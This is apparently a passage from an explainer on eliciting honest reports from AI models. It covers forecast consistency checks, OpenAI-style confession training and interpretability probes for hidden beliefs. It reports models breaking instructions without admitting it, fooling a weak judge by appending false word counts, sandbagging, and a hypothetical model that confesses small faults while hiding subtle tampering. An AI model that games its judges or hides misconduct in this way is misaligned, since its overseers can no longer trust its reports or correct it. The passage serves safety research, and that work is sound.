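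The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier penalties varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in their training data, which would affect their accuracy scores. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

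Consistency isn't a safe training target, even though it correlates highly with accuracy among existing models. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks, and Andrews and Sarkar note that one who is certain of a single absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. Adjustment can also spoil a good forecast, which *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes as "stealing" strength from related forecasts. If a model says 90% for an event and 30% for its opposite, lowering both by ten points makes them consistent but worsens the first if it was right.

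Training on real outcomes, where they are available, may be a better way to make a model's forecasts consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which such training reduced the contradictions that Paleka and colleagues measure, although it didn't target them.

For ELK, consistency checks catch a verdict predictor only where the overseer's verdicts contradict each other. In the vault, giving 95% to "the diamond is there" and 5% to "the diamond is gone" is the wrong way round, but the two probabilities are consistent, so the error cannot be detected by comparing them.

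### Rewarding confessions separately

A model has an incentive to hide a shortcut if admitting it would lower the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved and says whether it did. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

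OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often it misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean it failed to admit about one violation in five.

In another experiment, a weak judge that was bad at counting evaluated both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

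*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a judge that is easy to fool about an answer might still encourage honest confessions. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the model does better using the trick. In its confession, the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can readily check the explanation.

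Suppose a confession scores one point if the judge accepts it, whether it claims innocence or admits misconduct. Let d be the chance that the judge would notice the misconduct without help, and m the chance that he would misunderstand or reject an honest admission. Claiming innocence scores 1 − d on average and admitting the misconduct scores 1 − m, so honesty scores higher only if m is less than d. In the programming example d is 50%, so honesty scores higher even if the judge misunderstands or rejects almost half of honest admissions.

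A commenter on Barak and colleagues' LessWrong post described a case where the condition fails. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering and a 5% chance of not understanding the explanation, the model does better by confessing to a few small faults and leaving out the tampering. This is the ELK problem again, because d gets smaller as the misconduct gets harder to check.

The commenter suggested a bonus for the most serious thing the model accurately confesses. In this example, a bonus of about 0.05 points would be enough. If the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the confession, the bonus would have to be about 4 points, and the model might then gain by inventing misconduct that the judge would believe. Someone replying for the researchers said they were giving the judge more computing time and penalising omissions heavily. With the commenter's numbers,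 the penalty for a discovered omission would have to be more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood confession.

Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat, so that they can recognise an honest confession. This makes d large for the planted cases, but it doesn't show whether the model will confess to cheating in other cases, especially if it can tell which ones are planted.

Another participant argued that training a language model mostly strengthens habits it already has, possibly including honest reporting, and that occasional wrong rewards might not matter much. A reply objected that the wrong rewards are biased rather than random, because correctly predicting the verdict is rewarded whenever an honest answer is, and sometimes when an honest answer isn't. So training would favor honesty only if the model were already inclined toward it, and the impossibility theorem assumes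 that developers can't count on that.

Barak and colleagues report that later training made confessions more explicit on most tests, but confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Most of those failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out what they didn't think to ask about. In a small reproduction with a model of about 8 billion parameters, the blogger abhishuoza found that confessions became more honest with training but depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work.

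### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Researchers can also try to find a model's beliefs in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of relying on its answers. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) tested this on a model that plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "dance", but refuses to say it. They used two tools to recover the word. The logit lens translates the activity at an intermediate stage into the words the model would be likely to produce from it. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into many separate features, one of which may respond to dancing.

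This was a favourable test because the researchers knew the secret and could immediately tell whether they had found it. A model's belief about whether a camera is showing the truth may not correspond to a single word, and nobody can confirm that researchers have identified it correctly.

A common way to look for beliefs of this kind is to train a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Yamin and colleagues object that probes usually need labelled examples, which bring in outside information and make it harder to treat the result as the model's own belief. Labelled examples also bring back the problem of telling the two reporters apart. If people labelled only the statements they could check, a probe that tracks the model's belief would fit the labels as well as one that tracks the expected verdict.

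*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* recounts how Burns and others found patterns of internal activity that track truth, without using labels for which statements were true. Their method looks for a quantity whose values for a statement and its negation add up to one, as probabilities do. The expected verdict of a consistent overseer also has this property, so the method could find that instead. Researchers can test for this on a model in which they planted a secret, but they then have to assume that beliefs the model acquired in ordinary training take a similar form.
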